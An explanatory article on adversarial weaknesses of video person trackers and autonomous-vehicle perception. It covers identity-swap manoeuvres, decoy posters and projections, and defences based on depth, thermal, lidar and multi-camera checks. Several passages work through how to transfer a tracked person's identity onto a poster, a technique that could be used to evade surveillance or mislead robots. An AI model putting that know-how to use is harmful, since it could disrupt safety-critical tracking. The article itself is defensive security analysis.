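Distinct clothes made little consistent difference to SORT, ByteTrack and OC-SORT, which ignore appearance. They helped BoT-SORT and StrongSORT, and Deep OC-SORT in two of the three views. But Wang and colleagues found that DeepSORT, which gives position no weight in its matching cost, did worse than any tracker in the table. It swapped the identity numbers of people in distinct clothes in 22.5% to 30% of ordinary crossings, and of people in both kinds of clothing in 50% to 75% of crossings with the manoeuvres. Wang and colleagues explain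 that when two people overlap, the box around one also contains part of the other, so the stored appearance becomes mixed. This result comes from real footage without a decoy or an attack, and it supports the concern that DeepSORT's stored vectors can make a match to the right person less likely.

A swapped identity number can affect how a car drives even if nobody steps into the road. In one simulation with Baidu's Apollo driving software, two people walked along a pavement and one of them, the attacker, performed the manoeuvre. The software attached the attacker's past positions to the target, so the target appeared to turn towards the road, and the car braked hard to avoid a collision that was not going to happen.

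### Could a person leave their number on a poster this way?

AdvTraj needs another tracked object whose prediction is slightly wrong, so a steadily detected poster with its own track is a poor partner.

A person's track can transfer to a poster that has no track of its own. Suppose someone walks towards the poster at 12 pixels per frame, which is about 1.1 metres per second at 10 frames per second, and stops abruptly 12 pixels away. In the next frame, the track's predicted position is exactly on the poster. If the detector detects the poster for the first time in that frame, the poster's box has an IoU of 1 with the prediction, and the person's box has an IoU of 0.67. SORT therefore matches the existing track to the poster and starts a new one for the person.

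In the next frame, the old track's predicted position is 12 pixels past the poster and 24 pixels past the person, while the new track is exactly on the person. The old identity number therefore stays on the poster, although the detector never missed the person. The two boxes survive duplicate removal at a threshold of 0.7, but not at 0.5. At 30 frames per second, the same person would be only 4 pixels from the predicted position when they stopped, so this is mainly a risk with low frame rates or fast movement. Nobody seems to have tested it. The timing would rarely be right by chance, although people do stop in front of posters to look at them.

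### The price of strict rules

StrongSORT's results give mixed support for stricter motion rules. The manoeuvres almost never transferred an identity to the target, but in the rooftop tests the attacker's own number changed in 60% of attempts. BoT-SORT also mostly avoided giving the number to the wrong person, but the attacker's number changed in 80% of the rooftop attempts. Wang and colleagues explain that sudden changes of speed put the person too far from the predicted position for the tracker to continue the track.

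Wang and colleagues do not report how often those numbers change in ordinary crossings, so it is unclear how much of the loss the manoeuvres caused. But their figures do show that counting only transferred identities makes a tracker look safer than it is. A new number may be enough for someone who wants to escape surveillance, and a service robot that follows one person fails if it loses that person, even if nobody else receives the number.

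Wang and colleagues' proposed defences involve the same trade-off. They suggest adjusting the motion model to allow for abrupt movements, but warn that this could cause more identity switches when nobody is attacking. They also suggest models for more complicated movement, such as particle filters, which follow many possible positions at once. StrongSORT's adaptive filter may have helped it resist the manoeuvres, but Wang and colleagues did not test the filter separately from the rest of the tracker. A more flexible model could also make a track's sudden stop at a poster more likely to pass as normal.

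A track can continue after a doubtful movement. Man and colleagues recommend reporting an anomaly to the software that plans the car's actions instead of telling it to ignore the object, and Muller and colleagues suggest responding more strongly when several alarms come in a row. A people tracker could similarly keep the number but mark it as uncertain until it had compared appearance or obtained other evidence. A follow-me drone could then hover briefly instead of following the poster, and someone who had merely stopped would keep their number.

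## Depth, heat and a second camera: telling a person from a picture

Bounding boxes from one camera may not be enough to tell a poster from a person standing still. But a print reproduces only a person's colours and outline, while other sensors can measure depth, movement, body heat and position on the floor.

### Depth

A stereo camera takes two pictures at once through lenses a fixed distance apart. A nearby point shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one. Gammelli and colleagues give the relation between this shift, called the disparity, and depth:

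depth = distance between the lenses × focal length / disparity

The focal length and the disparity are both in pixels. If the lenses are 12 centimetres apart and the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels.

The obvious test is whether the figure is flat. If the visible front of a person spans 20 centimetres in depth, the disparity varies across it by 1.4 pixels at 4 metres, but by only 0.24 pixels at 10 metres. A disparity error of a quarter of a pixel would hide the variation at 10 metres, so the test works only at close range.

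Comparing the figure's depth with that of its surroundings works from further away. A poster is at the same depth as the wall around it. If the wall is 11 metres away and a person stands a metre in front of it, their disparities differ by about 1.1 pixels. But this test would reject someone leaning against the wall and accept a free-standing cardboard figure.

A tracker could also check whether an object's depth fits the track, without deciding what the object is. In the SORT example, the picture was between the camera and the walkway, perhaps on a glass partition. If the partition is 10 metres from the camera and the walkway is 12 metres away, matching a person's track to the picture would mean the person had jumped 2 metres towards the camera in one frame. A limit of 1 metre per frame would rule out this match, even if the decoy were a mannequin. The limit would not help with a cardboard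 figure right beside the person.

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses rather than by matching two pictures, but its points are farther apart on more distant objects. If its scan lines are 2 degrees apart, about five cross a person 1.7 metres tall at 10 metres, and only two or three at 20 metres. That may be enough to locate the person but not to recognise a human body.

Estimating depth from a single picture is riskier, because a printed image can contain the same visual cues as a real scene. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) introduces 26 test scenes with flat patterns that look like holes or transparent surfaces, and reports that they easily fool single-image methods. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses anamorphic pictures, which look right only from a particular viewpoint, to make camera detectors report objects that aren't there. Neither result is about photographs of people, but a network that mistakes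 a flat picture of a hole for a real one might also estimate a printed person to be three-dimensional.

### Movement and heat

Radar measures an object's distance and how fast it is moving towards or away from the sensor. It works well in fog and rain but has a lower resolution than cameras or lidar, according to *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars.

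Radar can show that someone is walking towards it, but a lack of measured movement doesn't show that a figure is printed. A real person may be standing still or walking mostly across the radar's line of sight. Someone walking at 1.1 metres per second at 80 degrees to that line approaches the radar at only about 0.2 metres per second.

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit. In cool surroundings, a person's face and hands are usually warmer than their clothes, while a poster is close to the temperature of the wall. The difference shrinks on a hot day, and sunlight can warm the dark parts of a poster more than the light parts. Ordinary glass blocks the wavelengths most thermal cameras use, so a person behind a glass partition would not show up.

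In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) suggest using disagreement between visible and thermal cameras as a warning. Their paper is a review and doesn't test how often this warning would be right.

### A person who seems to stand behind the wall

Given a camera's position and direction, a tracker can convert a point in the image into a place on the floor. For a person, it typically uses the bottom of the bounding box, where the feet should be.

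Suppose a camera is 3 metres above the floor and 10 metres from a wall, and the feet of a figure on a poster are half a metre above the floor. The line from the camera to the printed feet drops 2.5 metres over those 10 metres. It would have to continue for another 2 metres to reach the floor, so the tracker places the person 2 metres behind the wall. In general, with the camera at height H and the printed feet at height h:

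distance to the floor point = distance to the poster × H / (H − h)

With a floor plan, one camera is enough to rule out this position. The height is also suspicious, because a person at the calculated distance would have to be 2.04 metres tall to appear the same size as the 1.7-metre printed figure.

But if the picture is on a glass partition and the walkway is 2 metres behind it, the calculated position is on the walkway, where a person could be. A printed figure 1.4 metres tall would also pass the height check, because it would appear to be 1.68 metres tall.

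A second camera can resolve this. Suppose it is also 3 metres high and 10 metres from the partition, but 10 metres to the right of the first camera, which is directly opposite the picture. The first camera places the feet straight behind the picture, while the second places them 2 metres further left along the walkway. Both cameras would place a real person's feet in the same spot, apart from measurement errors.

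For two cameras at the same height, the disagreement is:

distance between floor points = distance between cameras × h / (H − h)

If the tracker allows a disagreement of half a metre, printed feet less than about 14 centimetres above the floor pass this check. A life-size cutout standing on the floor passes with no disagreement, because its feet are where both cameras place them. A camera to the side or behind may still reveal the cutout, which looks only 71% as wide from an angle of 45 degrees and shows blank cardboard from the back.

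The next table lists cases in which each check would fail. They follow from what the sensors measure, not from tests.

| Check | Decoy that could pass | Real person who could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate from the wall | free-standing cutout | someone leaning against the wall |
| Shaped like a body | mannequin | someone far away |
| Moving, according to radar | cutout on a vehicle | someone standing still |
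| Warm like a body | heated mannequin | someone behind glass |
| Same floor position from two cameras | cutout standing on the floor | someone whose feet are hidden |

### A car that braked for a projection

An extra sensor helps little if the software acts on the camera alone. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road in front of a Tesla Model X. The car had radar and ultrasonic sensors, and the picture had no depth, but the car still braked from 18 to 14 miles per hour.

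Nassi and colleagues think this is probably because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car reacts to an object even when only the camera detects it. They inferred this without access to Tesla's software. Such a policy would make sense for braking, because hitting a pedestrian is worse than stopping for a picture.

They then built a check that uses only the camera. Four small neural networks each examine one aspect of a detected object:

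- The context network looks at the area around the object to judge whether it belongs there.
- The surface network looks for unrealistic textures, such as bricks showing through a projected image.
- The light network looks for unusual brightness.
- The depth network uses the way pixels move between frames. When the camera moves, nearby things shift more than distant ones, while a flat picture moves together with its surface.

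A final network combines their findings. Nassi and colleagues report that the combined system detected 99.4% of false objects without rejecting any real ones. A single network trained on the same task detected 97.6%.

However, the objects in this test were road signs, and the false ones were projections. The car braked for a projected pedestrian, but the error rates don't measure how well the defence would reject a picture of a person.

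Some of the checks would be less useful against an ordinary poster. Paper isn't unusually bright, and a good print has a smooth surface. Location is also less of a clue, because people can stand almost anywhere, while signs stand in predictable places. A frame around the figure might still reveal a poster. The depth check should work better for people than for signs, because real signs are also flat. But it needs a moving camera, so it would not work with a fixed surveillance camera.

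The test set contained 5,108 images. Even if all of them had shown real signs, finding no errors would still allow a true error rate of up to about 0.06%. At that rate, a surveillance system that checked ten boxes in each of 30 frames per second could reject a real person about once every six seconds if errors were independent. As with the body-part check, requiring several rejections in a row would make these mistakes less frequent.

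### Rejecting a match or keeping a track alive

How a system combines its sensors' data determines whether an extra sensor can prevent a capture. Khan and colleagues distinguish early fusion, which combines the data before detection, from late fusion, which gives each sensor its own detector and combines the results.

With late fusion, engineers can write a veto, a rule that uses one sensor's data to reject another's detections. But an early-fusion network has to learn from its training data that a flat figure isn't a person, and it has little chance to learn this if the data contains no pictures of people labelled as background.

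Letting one sensor veto another's detections makes the system miss real people more often. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a real person in 10% of frames, independently of each other, and only the camera detects a poster as a person. A system that accepts a detection from either sensor misses the person in 1% of frames but also accepts the poster. A system that requires both rejects the poster but misses the person in 19% of frames. During those frames, the person's track can coast without moving onto the poster, though it may end if the gap is too long.

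A robot or car can use different rules for different decisions. It could treat anything that either sensor detects as an obstacle, but require both sensors to agree before assigning an existing identity number to a new detection. The car might still brake for a picture, but the picture would not take over a pedestrian's track.

The camera and lidar boxes must also match in distance. Khan and colleagues describe late fusion that pairs a camera box with a lidar box if they overlap enough in the image. In the SORT example, the person's box and the poster's box have an IoU of 0.67 when they are 12 pixels apart. A rule that compared only overlap could therefore use a lidar box on the person to confirm the camera box on the poster.

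#### A camera and lidar on a construction site

Chen and colleagues' robot for following construction workers uses lidar to find moving objects and a camera to label them. A poster on a wall doesn't move, so it shouldn't start a track. But the system matches camera boxes to lidar objects only by horizontal direction, and a match extends the track's life.

The lidar prevents the poster from starting a track but not from continuing one. For example, a worker might stop between the robot and the poster, then walk behind a stack of bricks that hides them from the lidar. The camera's box on the poster is still in the direction where the worker stood, so the box can continue the worker's old track there. If the worker reappears too far from that track, the system gives them a new one.

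Chen and colleagues tested the system for 150 seconds while two people laid bricks indoors, with no decoys. Adding the camera almost doubled the number of position estimates, from 1,038 to 2,061, mainly because the system kept tracking people who had stopped moving. The average error in a person's distance from the robot rose from 0.18 to 0.30 metres. Chen and colleagues expect combining the sensors to reduce the camera's false positives, but say they have not analysed the trade-off between the sensors statistically.

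#### Cameras that share identity numbers

*Fully Distributed Multi-View 3D Tracking in Real-Time* (Hernandez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes MV3DT, a tracker for networks of cameras with overlapping views. Each camera has its own tracker, which converts boxes to floor positions by assuming that people stand on the floor and modelling each one as a cylinder 1.65 metres tall. It then shares these positions and their identity numbers with the other trackers.

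With this, the system could make the comparison in the glass-partition example, but its rules mainly use other cameras to keep tracks going. If one camera loses sight of a person, measurements from another can continue the track. A low-confidence detection can also start a track if it fits a person another camera is tracking. A detection can continue a track even if no other camera confirms it.

If a picture captures a person's track in one camera, a measurement from another camera could in principle return the track to the person. But MV3DT accepts that measurement only if the person is more visible in the other camera. It calculates visibility as the area of the detected box divided by the area the cylinder should fill, capped at 1. The printed figure that looks 2.04 metres tall fills more than the expected area, so its visibility is 1. No other camera can exceed that, so none can correct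 the track.

A later step compares the paths that different cameras have linked to the same number:

score = 1 / (1 + typical distance between the paths)

The typical distance is the root mean square over the frames that the paths have in common. If the paths are 2 metres apart, the score is 0.33. When the score falls below a threshold, the system stops treating the two tracks as the same person, and the older track keeps the identity number. If the camera facing the picture was the first to track the person, the number stays on the picture even though the system has detected the disagreement.

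Hernandez and colleagues tested MV3DT only on ordinary footage and a simulated warehouse. On WILDTRACK, a set of videos from seven cameras around a plaza, it reached an IDF1 of 96.5, compared with 25.0 when the cameras did not communicate. Much of that improvement probably comes from giving each person one ID number across all seven cameras, and IDF1 doesn't measure how well the system rejects pictures. The test covered only the last 20 seconds of the videos. On SCOUT, a harder set filmed along a 450-metre path, IDF1 was 41.7.

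### Objects that mislead several sensors

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) challenged the assumption that at least one sensor will give the right answer. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, they used knowledge of how a camera detector and a lidar detector worked to change the shapes of virtual objects until neither detector found them.

The researchers tested a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car in 100 driving scenes each, using several combinations of detectors. Both detectors missed the object in at least 91% of scenes. With a small 3D-printed cone on a model road, the attack worked at 85% to 90% of the positions tested. Random changes of about the same size to the cone's shape fooled both detectors in only 8% of scenes, so ordinary damage is much less likely to have this effect.

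This attack hides an object instead of creating a false person. It matters for identity capture because a missed detection can lead the tracker to assign a person's track to a picture, but Cao and colleagues did not test the attack on people.

Their results also show how a veto could reject real objects. In a test with a lidar on a full-size vehicle, the detector found an ordinary 75-centimetre box in 85% of frames, but found the modified version in only one frame out of 108. The laser points from the modified box were still present, but the detector did not recognise them as an object. A simpler check for points in front of the wall might therefore catch an object that a trained detector misses.

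An attack that creates a false object in several sensors would be closer to a decoy. Khan and colleagues simulated one by combining an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false lidar signals. They also found that existing defences do not account for consistency between sensors. But such an attack needs special equipment, and a poster normally affects only the camera.

#### Patterns that give the wrong depth

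Repeated patterns can mislead stereo cameras even without an attacker. To measure the disparity, the software must find the same point in both pictures, and on a striped surface several points look alike. With the stereo camera from the earlier example, a fence 10 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels. If its bars are 4 pixels apart and the software matches the wrong bar, it may calculate a disparity of 16 or 8 pixels, which would put the fence at 7.5 or 15 metres.

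*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports a test of this weakness on several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it appear enough closer than it was to trigger an automatic response such as braking. They also developed defences for both the conventional algorithms and the AI models, but the report gives no error rates for the attack or the defences.

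*DepthVanish* (2025) found that simply repeating an optimised texture misleads stereo software in digital tests but works poorly on a physical patch. Other designs can have larger effects. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2025) describes a texture that covers an entire object and makes it blend into the background in the depth measurements. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports a patch that still worked in low light, where more than 40% of the depth measurements were wrong.

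A wrong depth could make a picture appear to be on the walkway. It could also make the tracker reject a real person in a striped shirt because their distance seemed to jump. Either error would matter less if it had to last several frames before the tracker changed an identity number.

#### Clothes that hide people from thermal cameras

Dela Cruz and colleagues review patches and clothing that hide people from visible and infrared cameras at the same time. Some of the clothing has heating elements that the wearer can switch on. The patches and clothing are designed to stop a system from detecting a real person, so they don't show that a warm poster would pass as one. But a tracker that requires a thermal detection would lose the wearer's track even if it still detected them with its ordinary camera.

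### Range, calibration, cost and privacy

Small errors in a camera's direction cause large errors in position on the floor. For a camera 3 metres high, an error of half a degree in its tilt shifts the estimated position of a point 12 metres away by almost half a metre. At 24 metres, the same error shifts it by up to 1.8 metres, nearly as much as the disagreement in the glass-partition example. An operator therefore has to calibrate the cameras carefully and check them again after wind or maintenance has moved them. The cameras' clocks also have to agree. If they differ by a fifth of a second, a person walking at 1.1 metres per second appears in places 22 centimetres apart.

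Extra cameras cost less than lidar. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the price of a camera module at $30 to $80, roughly 10 to 100 times less than a lidar. These prices are for automotive parts and don't include the cost of installing or calibrating a surveillance system. Where existing cameras' views already overlap, an operator may need only new software, but a second camera can't check a picture outside its view.

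Extra cameras also collect more information about everyone who passes. MV3DT's cameras exchange positions and identity numbers, not images, but this still lets the system follow one person across the whole network. A depth sensor or thermal camera usually records less recognisable detail than an ordinary camera, so an operator could use either to get a second measurement at one badly placed poster without adding another video of people's faces.
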